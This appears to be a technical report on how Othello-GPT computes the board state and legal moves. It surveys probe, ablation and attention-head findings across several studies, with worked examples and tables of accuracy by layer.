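# How Othello-GPT computes the board: attention heads, neurons and dictionary features

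## The game, the model and the tools for looking inside it

Othello-GPT is a small transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, that predicts legal next moves from the written record of an Othello game. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, built it to find out whether a network trained only to predict the next item picks up surface regularities in its data or forms an internal model of the process that produced the data. The researchers gave the network neither the board nor the rules, but a simple classifier can read the contents of all 64 squares from its internal activations, and editing those activations changes the moves it predicts. How the network computes the board from a list of moves, and the legal moves from the board, is a separate and harder question.

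### Two moves of Othello

Black and White take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. The game starts with two discs of each colour on the four central squares, and Black moves first. Players must place each new disc on an empty square so that at least one unbroken straight run of opposing discs (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) lies between it and another disc of their own colour. Every disc in such a run, in any direction, flips to the mover's colour. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) note in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* that a player without a legal move must pass. The game ends when neither side can move.

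The empty square, the run of opposing discs and the closing disc form a board pattern. A square is legal when at least one pattern starts on it.

Here is the middle of the board through an opening move and a reply. Rows have letters and columns have numbers, as in Li and colleagues' paper.

```
     Start            Black plays C5     White plays C6

     3 4 5 6             3 4 5 6            3 4 5 6
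  C  . . . .          C  . . B .         C  . . B W
  D  . B W .          D  . B B .         D  . B W .
  E  . W B .          E  . W B .         E  . W B .
  F  . . . .          F  . . . .         F  . . . .
```

Black's new disc on C5 and its existing disc on E5 enclose the white disc on D5, which flips to black. White can now legally reply on C4, C6 or E6. White plays C6, enclosing D5 on the diagonal between C6 and E4, and the disc flips back to white.

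We can also describe the same discs from the point of view of the player about to move, calling that player's discs "mine" and the opponent's "theirs".

| Square | Start, Black to move | After C5, White to move | After C6, Black to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| C5 | empty | black, theirs | black, mine |
| C6 | empty | empty | white, theirs |
| D4 | black, mine | black, theirs | black, mine |
| D5 | white, theirs | black, theirs | white, theirs |
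| E4 | white, theirs | white, mine | white, theirs |
| E5 | black, mine | black, theirs | black, mine |

A disc that keeps its colour swaps its label each time the turn changes. D5 changes colour twice but is "theirs" throughout, because each player captures it just before the other's turn. The disc that a player has just placed is also always "theirs". Othello-GPT keeps track of the board in roughly this way.

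### The network

Each move is one token, an item from a fixed vocabulary. Li and colleagues' vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square outside the central four, so A4 is token 4 and H6 is token 58. The input does not indicate that A4 is next to A5. Nanda writes in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that the network receives the first 59 moves of a 60-move game and predicts the next move after each one.

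At every move position the network keeps a running vector x of 512 numbers, the residual stream. The vector starts out as a code for the move plus a code for its place in the game. Eight layers then add to it, each in two steps:

x′ = x + h₀ + h₁ + … + h₇

x″ = x′ + m

The h terms are the outputs of the layer's eight attention heads, m is the output of its feed-forward block (the MLP), and x″ passes to the next layer. After the last layer, the network takes the dot product of the stream with each move's "unembedding" vector to get that move's score, or logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. These formulas omit layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each component.

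Attention heads are the only parts that carry information from one move position to another, and they carry it forwards only. At position t a head adds

h(t) = Σ a(t,s) · O V x(s), summed over positions s up to t.

The matrix V maps the stream at position s from 512 numbers to 64, and O maps the result back to 512. Together they form the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes. The weights a(t,s) are positive and sum to 1. The QK circuit computes them by using two more matrices, Q and K, to compare the stream at t with the stream at s, so it determines which positions the head reads from. If a head puts weight 0.5 on move 1 and 0.5 on move 3, it adds half of O V x(1) and half of O V x(3) to the stream at the current position, and nothing from move 2.

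An MLP neuron works within a single position. Wong (2025), in *othello gpt 0*, writes it in one line:

N(x) = w_out · GELU(w_in · x)

A neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream and passes it through a curve called GELU, which is near zero for negative inputs and near the input itself for large positive ones. The result, its activation, scales a fixed vector that the neuron adds to the stream. A neuron can therefore compute a crude logical AND. Suppose each of three facts adds 2 to the sum and a constant subtracts 4. With all three facts present, the sum is 2 and the activation is 1.95. With two the activation is 0, and with one it is −0.05. Wong found a neuron roughly like this in a smaller model of the game. The neuron's input weights line up with "F2 is empty", "F3 is theirs" and "F4 is mine", which together form a complete board pattern, and its output raises the score for F2.

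*From States to Dynamics* (2026) gives Othello-GPT's size as 25.3 million parameters. This is consistent with 2,048 neurons per layer, four times the width of the stream, as in the GPT-2 design that the network follows. Each layer would then have 4 × 512² weights in its heads and 2 × 512 × 2,048 in its neurons, about 3.15 million in total. Eight layers would have 25.2 million, not counting the move and position codes.

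The training set held 20 million games of random legal play. Because the moves were random, the best possible prediction gives every legal move equal probability and illegal moves none, and the trained network comes close to this. In the games Nanda looked at, legal moves had log probabilities near −2 and illegal ones near −11, or probabilities of about one in seven and one in 60,000. Li and colleagues found that the network's top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when they retrained the network without any games that open with C5, a quarter of the game tree. They also trained a version on human championship games, which had a much higher error rate (5.17%) and which Nanda's work does not cover.

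### What happens to a passed turn

If the players strictly alternate, a network can tell whose turn it is by checking whether the number of tokens is odd or even. Forced passes can make this check unreliable, and published descriptions differ on how passes are recorded in the data. Li and colleagues list 60 words, none of them a pass, while Nanda counts 61 tokens and describes the extra one as a token for passing.

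A passed turn probably leaves no token. Sixty placements already fill the board, so a full game with written passes would not fit into the 60 tokens that Nanda describes. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) indirectly supports this reading. Baldwin's retrained model has a pass token in its vocabulary, yet Baldwin argues that counting tokens fails to show whose turn it is, because a pass lets one colour place two discs in a row. That argument only works if the pass is missing from the record, since a written pass would keep the tokens alternating between colours. This is not certain for Li and colleagues' model, but it is safest to assume that the players nearly always alternate, with exceptions mostly late in the game.

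Baldwin's model seems to carry an explicit signal for the colour to move. A classifier could read this signal with over 99% accuracy. When Baldwin reversed it after the first layer, the later layers rebuilt the board with ownership largely, though imperfectly, swapped. Wong's model was trained on games without passes, so whether a move's number is odd or even determines its colour. The model's encoding of move number already seems to record this.

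### One task in two halves

Predicting legal moves from a list of past moves has two parts, working out the board and then finding the patterns on it that make moves legal. A programmer would do the first part by updating a board after each move, but a transformer can't. A head in layer 3 reads earlier positions only as they stand on entry to layer 3, so a board that the network finishes in layer 5 at move 20 comes too late for layers 0 to 5 at move 21. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) point out in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that updating the board move by move would take about as many layers as there are moves. Othello-GPT has eight layers, so at every position it has to build the board more or less afresh, with only half-finished results from earlier positions.

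The second half looks easier, since each pattern involves one line of squares and no history. Nanda suggested using the board as a checkpoint and tracing separately how the early layers produce it and how the late layers use it. This division is rough, because Nanda and colleagues found positions, from about the middle of the game onwards, where the right set of legal moves emerges in an earlier layer than the complete board.

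### Probes, attribution and ablation

A linear probe is a classifier that researchers train on the network's activations after the network itself is finished. For each square it computes three scores,

scores = W x,

where W has one row of 512 weights for "mine", one for "theirs" and one for "empty", and the highest score wins. The rows double as directions in the stream. Subtract the "theirs" row from the "mine" row and the result is a single direction along which the stream moves one way when the disc is mine and the other way when it is theirs. Nanda builds an "empty" direction in a similar way, by taking the "empty" row and subtracting half of each of the others.

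A probe shows that a fact is readable, which falls short of showing that the network uses it. To test for use, researchers can push the stream along a probe direction d,

x → x + αd,

with α setting the strength, and check whether the predicted moves become those of the altered board.

Direct attribution works because the stream is a sum. If x is the move code plus the output of every head and neuron so far, then the reading d · x is the sum of d · (each of those terms). Suppose the reading for "D5 is theirs" is 3.0. It might break down into 0.5 from the move code, 1.8 from the heads of layer 0 and 0.7 from one neuron in layer 1. The same arithmetic works on the final score for a move, with the unembedding vector in place of d. Direct attribution misses indirect influence, such as a head whose output matters only because a later neuron takes it as input.

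Ablation captures some of that by replacing a component's activation with zero, or with its average over many games, and running the rest of the network as usual. Suppose a neuron has activation 2.0 and adds 0.5 to a move's score per unit of activation. Direct attribution gives it a contribution of 1.0. Setting the activation to zero should lower the score by 1.0, and setting it to an average of 0.4 should lower the score by 0.8, unless later components react to the change. They may well react in Othello-GPT, because Li and colleagues trained it with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages the network to develop backups. Nanda found suggestive evidence of this when the final MLP layer, which had been lowering one move's score, lowered it less after he altered an earlier part of the network. A small effect under ablation is therefore weak evidence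 that a component does nothing.

Besides single neurons and heads, researchers can study dictionary features, which are directions in a model's activations. Dictionary learning looks for a large set of these directions such that adding a few together approximates any given activation. A sparse autoencoder learns the features by reconstructing activations, and a transcoder learns them by reproducing an MLP layer's output from its input.

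### Mine, theirs, empty and flipped

The first attempt to read the board with linear probes failed. Li and colleagues trained the probes to classify each square as black, white or empty, and the error rate never fell below 20%. Probes with a hidden layer reduced the error rate to 1.7%, so they concluded that the network stores the board in a nonlinear form.

Nanda overturned that conclusion in 2023 after noticing a neuron in layer 5 that responded to white on one square and black on the next at odd moves, and to the reverse at even moves. The network was tracking whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. A direction for "D4 is mine" means "D4 is black" when Black is next and "D4 is white" when White is next, so for a linear probe that looks for a fixed colour, the signal changes sign at almost every move. Linear probes that Nanda and colleagues trained with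 the labels "mine", "theirs" and "empty" reach 99.6% accuracy at their best layer.

The network also uses the information these probes find. In 1,000 positions, Nanda and colleagues shifted the residual stream at every layer to flip the ownership of one disc, then compared the network's top choices with the legal moves on the altered board. The network averaged 0.10 wrong or missing moves, compared with 2.72 without the shift. Li and colleagues' much more elaborate editing method had averaged 0.12.

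The directions for different squares overlap, which complicates attribution. Baldwin flipped A1 in a position where this should not have changed the legal moves, but found that B2 flipped too and that a legal move on B4 lost most of its probability. It is unclear whether the overlap is in the network or in the probe, which may have learned that neighbouring discs tend to match. Wong describes a related problem in the smaller model, where the vector that raises the score for a move also points partly along the board directions of nearby squares. A neuron that only promotes a move can therefore look as if it updates the board.

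Nanda and colleagues also trained probes to find directions for the squares that the latest move had just flipped. Few discs flip on any one move, so a probe that always answered "not flipped" would be right most of the time. They therefore used the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses, and it peaked at 0.97. To test whether the network uses these directions, they chose a disc that had just flipped and subtracted its flipped direction from the stream. The predictions then largely matched a board on which the flip had not happened, with 0.49 errors on average against 1.69 without the edit. They had not expected to find a flipped direction, because a list of flips is what a move-by-move program would need and the network cannot run one, and they left its purpose unexplained. In the labels of the worked example, it marks the older discs that stay "theirs" while the rest of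 the board swaps over.

### Other models, other labels

Several studies trained their own models, and a finding about one model may not hold for another. The mine, theirs and empty encoding seems robust. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) recovered it with linear probes in newly trained networks, including some that had learned Othello variants with different flipping rules. But each training run starts from random weights, so there is no reason to expect an individual head or neuron, such as neuron 421, to play the same role in two networks.

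| Study | Network | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 8 layers, 8 heads, width 512 | The original; Nanda's post and the paper by Nanda and colleagues use its weights |
| Hazineh and colleagues | 1 to 8 layers, 1 or 8 heads | Legal moves from 94.9% of the time (one layer, one head) to 99.9% |
| Baldwin | 8 layers, width 512 | 5 million games in place of 20 million; 99.8% legal |
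| Wong | 8 layers, 8 heads, width 256 | 6×6 board, no passes, 6 million parameters |
| Chawla and colleagues | 8 layers, 8 heads, width 512 | Passing is a move of its own; some networks learn two games at once |

Labels also differ between studies. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses "mine" for the discs of the player who has just moved. From here on, this report uses "mine" for the discs of the player about to move, so that paper's "mine" becomes "theirs".

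This report numbers layers from 0 to 7, so Hazineh and colleagues' layer 6 is layer 5 here. It also numbers heads from 0. Nanda and colleagues must be counting heads from 1, because they mention a "head 8" in a layer with eight heads. Head 0.2 is head 2 of layer 0, and L1N421 is neuron 421 of layer 1.

Square names are the easiest to confuse because the studies label the board differently. Nanda numbers the columns from 0, so Nanda's C0 is Li and colleagues' C1. Wong uses letters for columns, and the dictionary-learning paper draws row A at the bottom. In *othello eval chat*, a dataset of Othello games, Black opens with c4, which is not a legal first move under Li and colleagues' labels. This report uses Li and colleagues' labels unless a note says otherwise.

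## How much of the board is known at each layer

Whether a move flips a disc depends on who owns the other discs in its line, which depends on earlier flips. Othello-GPT has too few layers to compute these flips one move at a time, but from layer 4 onwards a linear probe classifies about 99% of the squares correctly.

### Why eight layers cannot replay a game

Let B(t) be the board after move t, and m(t) the move itself. Replaying the game means computing

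B(t) = f(B(t−1), m(t))

again and again, where f adds the new disc and flips the discs it encloses. On any one square the bookkeeping is simple. Suppose that the players strictly alternate, and that someone placed a disc on the square k moves ago and it has flipped n times since. The disc is "theirs" if k + n is even and "mine" if k + n is odd. The list of moves gives k directly. The hard part is n, because each flip depends on the colours of a whole line of discs at the time.

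Layer ℓ can read earlier moves only as layer ℓ−1 left them. *The Recurrent Transformer* (2026) describes this as a limit of essentially one interaction per layer between any two positions. Let d(t) be the first layer whose output contains the finished board B(t). In a network that replays the game one move per layer,

d(t) ≥ d(t−1) + 1.

Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) make the same point in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* about anything a transformer has to track step by step. They argue that each new state is deeper in the network than the last, until no layers remain.

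The opening from the previous section, continued for three more moves, shows how the dependence builds up.

```
   After 2. C6      After 3. D6      After 4. E6      After 5. D7

     3 4 5 6 7        3 4 5 6 7        3 4 5 6 7        3 4 5 6 7
  C  . . B W .     C  . . B W .
  D  . B W . .     D  . B B B .     D  . B B W .     D  . B B B B
  E  . W B . .     E  . W B . .     E  . W W W .     E  . W W W .
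```

| Move | Flips | What the flips depend on | First layer that could finish the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Black C5 | D5 | The starting position | 0 |
| 2. White C6 | D5 | Move 1 turned D5 black | 1 |
| 3. Black D6 | D5 | Move 2 turned D5 white | 2 |
| 4. White E6 | D6, E5 | D6 and E5 are black, C6 and E4 white | 3 |
| 5. Black D7 | D6 | Move 4 turned D6 white, move 3 turned D5 black | 4 |

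At this rate, layer 7 would finish computing the board as it stands after move 8, leaving no layer to find the legal moves. The model would be unable to compute the board for the other 50 or so moves of the game.

Othello-GPT therefore can't have a component that computes the current flips from the finished previous board, because that component would need its own earlier output as input. The information a layer receives from earlier moves has to be unfinished, perhaps a board that is right in most places or a set of guesses that are usually correct. This is one reason to suspect that the network adds up many local rules of thumb, a hypothesis that the neuron surveys test.

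### What the limit leaves open

The argument rules out one method, and exact methods remain. Mozer and colleagues note that for some tasks the whole chain of updates collapses into a single function of the starting state and all the inputs,

B(t) = g(B(0), m(1), …, m(t)),

which a network might compute without passing through the boards in between.

Othello has partial shortcuts of this kind. Every move in the record is legal, so Black's D6 at move 3 must have flipped something. Four of the squares next to D6 hold discs (C5, C6, D5 and E5), but only D5 has another disc behind it. So move 3 flipped D5, which is now theirs, whatever moves 1 and 2 did to it. This reasoning doesn't use the discs' colours, only which squares are occupied, which the list of moves gives directly. But the same reasoning shows only that White's E6 at move 4 flipped D6, E5 or both, and deciding between these requires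 knowing the colours.

The network could also combine the moves in pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on, which would cover 64 moves in six rounds. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that a transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length can recognise regular languages, which amounts to tracking a system with a fixed number of states. The Othello board is such a system, though its number of states is enormous. To combine two stretches of a game, the network would need a summary of how each stretch transforms any board it might start from, and it is unclear whether 512 numbers could hold that.

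A method made up of many small, local checks can still be exact. For example, circuits that correctly add two numbers in a fixed number of steps also consist of many simple checks running in parallel.

The published theorems about the limits of fixed-depth transformers don't show that such a network cannot track an Othello board. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) gives the general result that a transformer of fixed depth cannot solve the hardest state-tracking problems at every input length, assuming that the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are different. Circuits in TC⁰ keep the same depth however long the input is, while those in NC¹ can grow deeper with the logarithm of its length. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) proves that following a chess board from a list of moves is one of these hardest problems, but the proof needs games of unlimited length, in which pieces can keep moving back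 and forth. An 8×8 Othello game has at most 60 placements, so a large enough network of fixed depth could in principle track the board in every game, and the obstacle for Othello-GPT is its particular size.

### Accuracy by layer

In 2023, Hazineh and colleagues trained a separate linear probe on each layer of their own eight-layer network, and Nanda and colleagues did the same for Li and colleagues' network. Nanda's group also applied the unembedding to each layer's output, as if the network ended there, and checked how often the top-scoring move was illegal.

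| After layer | Squares right, retrained network | Wrong squares per board | Squares right, Li and colleagues' network | F1 for flipped squares | Top move illegal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.8% | 5.9 | 90.9% | 0.75 | 21.5% |
| 1 | 94.8% | 3.3 | 94.8% | 0.86 | 15.2% |
| 2 | 97.1% | 1.9 | 97.2% | 0.92 | 11.2% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 1.1 | 98.3% | 0.95 | 7.9% |
| 4 | 99.1% | 0.6 | 99.0% | 0.96 | 4.9% |
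| 5 | 99.5% | 0.3 | 99.4% | 0.97 | 1.5% |
| 6 | 99.5% | 0.3 | 99.6% | 0.97 | 0.4% |
| 7 | 99.5% | 0.3 | 99.5% | 0.96 | 0.1% |

The third column shows the second as errors out of 64 squares. The last three columns come from Li and colleagues' network. Nanda and colleagues count layer outputs from 0 in some places and from 1 in others, so the rows are numbered on the assumption that each series starts with the output of layer 0.

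The accuracies for the two networks differ by at most 0.1 percentage points at every layer, although the networks were trained separately. Each layer up to layer 5 removes a little under half of the remaining errors, and then accuracy stops improving. *From States to Dynamics* reports the same plateau in a new measurement, made in November 2026, of Li and colleagues' network, with accuracies of 99.40%, 99.48% and 99.43% after the last three layers.

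Most of the errors in the early layers are about which player owns a piece. Nanda and colleagues found that a probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy after layer 0's attention heads have run but before its neurons have. That is less than one mistake per board, compared with about six when the full board state, including ownership, is read after layer 0.

Still, 90.8% after a single layer seems like a lot for a network that can't yet have followed any chain of flips. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, offers a way to judge it. Garg trained classifiers on simple summaries of the move list, which record who placed each disc but never work out a flip. They got 81% of squares right with the labels mine, theirs and empty. A probe shows that the network has computed something about flips only to the extent that it beats this baseline, so Garg measures the share of the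 remaining gap that the probe closes:

share = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

For the first layer this gives (0.908 − 0.81) / 0.19, or roughly half, though the figure is imprecise because the baseline and the probe accuracy come from different experiments. For a linear probe with an accuracy of 0.99, Garg's own calculation gives 92%. The older linear probes for black, white and empty score below zero on this scale, because their 74% accuracy is lower than the 80% that the simple summaries achieve with those labels.

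Hazineh and colleagues also found that a probe on the first layer is about equally accurate in networks with one, four and eight layers. The first layer seems to extract about the same amount of the board however many layers follow it.

### Accuracy by move number

These averages cover whole games, so they don't show how accuracy changes during a game. In Li and colleagues' network, each layer represents who owns each disc very accurately up to some point in the game, and less accurately after that.

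The replay recurrence predicts something similar but far more severe. Layer 0 would have the right board after move 1, layer 1 after move 2 and so on, with accuracy dropping sharply beyond that point. We can estimate what this would do to the averages. Suppose a network that replays the game gets the first eight boards perfectly right by its last layer, and does no better than Garg's baseline on the rest. Over the 59 moves that the network receives, its accuracy would be

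(8 × 1 + 51 × 0.81) / 59 ≈ 0.84.

Layer 0 of the real network already beats that. Strict pairing, the logarithmic scheme, also fits poorly if we again assume that later boards are no better than the baseline. It would cover 16 moves by layer 3, for an average of about 0.86, but the measured figure is 0.98. So the early layers must get a lot of information about long games in some other way. This information is imperfect, since accuracy declines as the game goes on.

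Some of the decline remains even in the best layers. Nanda and colleagues found that the probes become less accurate towards the end of the game, and in a growing share of positions no layer has all 64 squares right. They suggest two explanations but don't know which is right. The network may have an easier way to find legal moves late in the game, which makes a perfect board unnecessary. Or it may have developed that easier way because late boards are hard for it to compute.

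*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) partly supports the first explanation. The paper compares squares that affect the next legal moves with squares that don't, using a smaller, six-layer Othello network. Probes predict the states of the irrelevant squares less well in every layer, and the gap grows with depth.

To find out why the network represents the irrelevant squares, Rofin and colleagues split each training update into three parts. One comes from predicting the next move, another from later predictions that use the current position through attention, and the third from using the same weights at every move. The first part had no clear effect on how well the network represents these squares, while the other two improved it.

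This fits the fixed-depth argument well. A partial board computed at move 20 is useful even where it doesn't matter for predicting move 21, because higher layers can use it at later moves. Deeper layers have fewer layers above them that can do this. The last layer has none, so its output is used only to predict the next move.

### Squares that change back and forth

The average error falls steadily from layer to layer, but the readings for individual squares fluctuate. In readings from 2024, the probability that the probe gives to "theirs" on a single square often rises, falls and rises again between layers 0 and 4, in different games and at different stages of a game. We would expect this if the layers were adding up many rules that are usually but not always right, so that later rules outweigh earlier mistakes. The average can still improve at each layer, as long as the layer corrects more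 errors than it introduces.

These readings all come from one probe, trained on layer 6 and applied to every layer. If the direction for "D3 is theirs" shifts between layer 1 and layer 6, the probe will misread layer 1, and some of the apparent change between layers could be an artefact. Nanda and colleagues trained a probe for each layer and found that the probes' directions were similar, so the whole effect is unlikely to be spurious. Repeating the measurement with a separate probe for each layer would show how much of it is real.

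### When the legal moves appear

The last column of the table shows no sharp boundary between computing the board and finding legal moves. After layer 0, about six squares are still wrong, but the top-scoring move is already legal almost four times out of five. With the same unembedding, an untrained network gets an illegal top move 85.6% of the time. The trained network's error rate then falls at every layer, with the largest proportional drops in layers 5 to 7, just as the board reading stops improving. The board is mostly final around layer 5, and the last two layers determine most of the moves.

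In the early scores, empty squares that touch a disc but are not legal tend to score higher than other illegal squares. A legal move always has an occupied neighbour, so adjacency is a sensible first filter. The later layers then have to remove the squares that pass this filter but don't complete a board pattern.

Checking only that the highest-scoring move is legal is a fairly easy test. Nanda and colleagues also used a stricter one. They found the first layer where the highest-scoring moves were exactly the legal ones, and compared it with the first layer where all 64 squares were right. From around move 30, the moves are sometimes right at an earlier layer than the full board, and this becomes more common as the game goes on.

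The network may not need all 64 squares to find the legal moves, since a wrong disc in a far corner may not affect any of them. So Nanda and colleagues repeated the comparison, first requiring only 90% of the squares to be right, and then only the squares that make the legal moves legal. In both cases, the network still sometimes got the moves right before it got the required squares right.

Late in the game, most of the few empty squares are likely to be legal, so a cruder method could work. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network might combine "this square is empty" with facts such as whether the square is on the border or has the player's own discs around it. But the network still uses its internal board at this stage. When they edited the ownership or emptiness of squares on that board in 1,000 positions after move 30, the predictions followed the altered board, with an average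 of 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without the edit. The early layers may produce a rough prediction that the later layers refine using the board.

### Readable is not the same as used

A probe can read the board accurately from a layer even if the network doesn't use the board there, so Hazineh and colleagues tested for use by editing one layer at a time. They took two possible moves from the same position, changed the activations after the second move so that the probe would read the board left by the first, and checked whether the network's predictions changed to match. Across 50 games, the edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had almost no effect in the last two layers, although the probe is at or near its most accurate there.

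Their weaker results late in the game seem to conflict with those of Nanda and colleagues, who could still steer the predictions after move 30, but the methods differ. Nanda and colleagues edited several layers at once and found that an edit has to cover enough layers to work. After an edit to only one layer, later components may still pick up traces of the original board from elsewhere in the stream, or restore it. A later test also shows that the final MLP can work without much of what the middle layers write directly to the stream.

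The clearest case is Hazineh and colleagues' one-layer network, where a probe recovers the board about as well as the first layer's probe does in the deeper networks, but editing that board doesn't change the predicted moves as it should. The edit comes after the network's only heads and neurons have run, so none of them can use the altered board to compute a move.

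## Attention heads: whose moves they read and what they copy

Only attention heads carry information from one move position to another, so anything the early layers contain about a game's history came through them. Most of Othello-GPT's heads read the moves of only one player at a time. According to the most detailed explanation of their output, they copy the colour of each disc from earlier positions. This explanation fits much of the output, but far from all of it.

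### Stripes

A head's attention weights form a triangular grid, with a row for each position and a column for each position it can read. In many heads the grid is striped, because the weights along a row alternate between large and almost zero. Each position holds one move and the players take turns, so a striped head reads one player's moves and skips the other's.

In 2023 Hazineh and colleagues sorted the heads into four types. "Mine" heads read the moves of the player about to move, and "theirs" heads read the opponent's moves. First-token heads read only the first move of the game. Last-token heads read either the latest move or the one before it.

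After move 6, with Black to play, a mine head reads moves 1, 3 and 5, and a theirs head reads moves 2, 4 and 6. After move 7 it is White's turn, so the mine head reads moves 2, 4 and 6, and the theirs head reads moves 1, 3, 5 and 7. A theirs head therefore reads the position it is writing to, while a mine head skips it. In *Probing Emergent World Representations in Transformer Networks*, Chiu, Hazineh and Zhang tell the two apart by the main diagonal of the attention grid, which is filled for a theirs head and almost empty for a mine head.

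The information a head reads from a move depends on the head's layer. In layer 0, the stream at each position encodes only the move and its number, so heads in that layer can pass on which squares are filled and who filled them, but nothing about flips. From layer 1 onwards, the stream also holds an estimate of the whole board after that move. A mine head in layer 3 therefore reads the boards after the player's own moves, to the extent that layers 0 to 2 have computed them.

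### The four types by layer

These are the shares that Hazineh and colleagues found in their own eight-layer network, with the layers renumbered from 0.

| Layer | Mine | Theirs | First-token | Last-token | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5% | 25.0% | 0% | 0% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 25.0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 87.0% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 62.3% | 25.0% | 0% | 12.5% | 0.2% |
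| 5 | 49.9% | 37.5% | 0.0% | 0% | 12.6% |
| 6 | 10.2% | 11.5% | 28.8% | 0% | 49.5% |
| 7 | 0.2% | 26.5% | 25.8% | 23.4% | 24.2% |

Each layer has eight heads, so one head is 12.5% of a layer. Mine and theirs heads make up 70% of all heads in the network, and nearly every head in layers 2 and 3 is one or the other. Hazineh and colleagues write that the first four layers contain only these two types, but by their own count, three heads in layer 0 and two in layer 1 fit none of the four types.

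Li and colleagues' network has a similar mix in layer 0, where Nanda and colleagues list two heads that read only "my" moves and three that read only "yours". The table has the same counts with the labels swapped. The two papers also give opposite labels to heads 0.0 and 0.3, assuming both count heads from 1. This may be a coincidence, since head numbers should not correspond across separately trained networks. But it could also mean that the papers use "mine" in opposite senses, so it is best to check each head's label against its diagonal.

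In the early layers, mine and theirs heads spread their attention over the whole game so far, while in later layers they attend only to the most recent moves. This makes sense if the heads are collecting information about the board. The boards available to layer 1 contain many mistakes, so it helps to use many of them, whereas by layer 5 the most recent boards are nearly perfect.

Even in Chiu and colleagues' one-layer network, all eight heads show alternating stripes, and they include a clear mine head and a clear theirs head. The heads have no earlier estimate of the board to read, so they can only be gathering each player's moves. Separating the moves this way is still useful, because the player who placed a disc is a fair first guess at who owns it.

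The head types that appear late are harder to explain. Chiu and colleagues suggest that the board is largely final by about layer 4, so that last-token heads can collect the finished result from the latest positions. One kind of last-token head reads the player's own last move and another reads the opponent's. The researchers are unsure what first-token heads do, but mention that heads may simply attend to the first token when they are inactive. Attention weights must sum to 1, so even an inactive head has to put its weight somewhere.

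### Patterns that barely change between games

The heads attend to nearly the same positions in the move sequence whatever the moves are. In a sample of 200 games, the variance of the attention weights between games, averaged over the heads, was only 0.0007, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.026. A striped head that divided its attention equally among ten moves would give each a weight of 0.1, so a typical weight might vary by about a quarter of its size.

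The table of head types also suggests that each head keeps the same type in every game, at least up to layer 5, because the shares in those layers are almost exact multiples of 12.5%. The shares in layer 6 are not, so some heads there probably change type from game to game.

Constant patterns make a head much simpler to analyse. If ā(t,s) is a head's average weight on position s when it writes to position t, then its output is approximately

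h(t) ≈ Σ ā(t,s) · O V x(s).

The weights no longer depend on the game, so the head performs almost the same linear operation on the earlier streams every time. It can't pick out the move that last flipped a certain disc, so any information about when a disc flipped must already be in those streams. The QK circuit needs little more than the move number or the colour that moved, and *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* traces the stripes in a smaller model to signals of this kind.

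An average over all heads can hide exceptions, such as head 2.5 in the 6×6 network described earlier. This head's attention pattern depends on the game. It attends to the position in the move sequence where a player moved to D5 (in that network's column-first labels), or to the first position if nobody has played there yet.

The developer of the 6×6 network found this head by measuring how much of each head's output lies along the "empty" directions. The direction for D5 alone explained over half the variance in head 2.5's output. When the head reads the move to D5, its output marks D5 as not empty, and when it falls back on the first token, its output marks D5 as empty. So a head that reads the first token isn't necessarily inactive, because here that token supplies a default answer. It is still unclear why the network needs this head, since a probe can already identify the empty squares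 from the activations after layer 0's heads.

### What the heads write

The OV circuit determines what a head writes, and the first attempt to interpret it found nothing. Chiu and colleagues examined the OV matrices of their one-layer network through their eigenvalues. An eigenvalue λ describes a vector v that the matrix only rescales:

O V v = λ v.

A head that copies what it reads has many positive eigenvalues. Chiu and colleagues expected no copying, because a legal move never repeats an earlier one. Consistent with this, they found about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. But the eigenvalues also looked like those of a random matrix, which the researchers could not explain.

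This is weak evidence about the deeper network. In a one-layer network, the heads read only the codes for moves and move numbers, so there are no disc colours for them to copy. The test could also miss copying in a deeper network. When a head copies a disc's owner from one player's turn to the other's, it needs to change "mine" to "theirs", which would give a negative eigenvalue. Overall counts of eigenvalues also don't show what the matrix does to the few directions that represent the board.

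A later bachelor's thesis project on Othello-GPT took a more direct approach and multiplied the probe directions by the OV matrices. For example, if d is the direction for "D4 is theirs", the product is O V d. The cosine similarity between O V d and the "theirs minus mine" direction for D4 shows which owner the head writes when it reads "theirs". The same calculation works for "mine" and for the flipped direction.

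The results led to a hypothesis called the Previous Color Circuit, in which mine and theirs heads copy each disc's colour from earlier positions. The MLP then only has to add the new disc and flip the captured discs.

### Copying a colour between turns

Labels swap every turn, so a head that reads position s and writes to position t should keep a disc's label if t − s is even and swap it if t − s is odd. "Theirs" heads read only positions at even distances and "mine" heads only those at odd distances, so each type can apply a single rule.

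| At the earlier position, the disc is | A theirs head should write | A mine head should write |
|---|---|---|
| Theirs | Theirs | Mine |
| Mine | Mine | Theirs |
| Just flipped, so theirs | Theirs | Mine |

The measured directions mostly agreed with the hypothesis. The exceptions concerned whether a head also writes "flipped" or "not flipped". If a disc is "mine", the latest move can't have flipped it, because the opponent now owns every disc that move flipped. The thesis author therefore expected heads that write "mine" to also write "not flipped", but the results didn't match this prediction.

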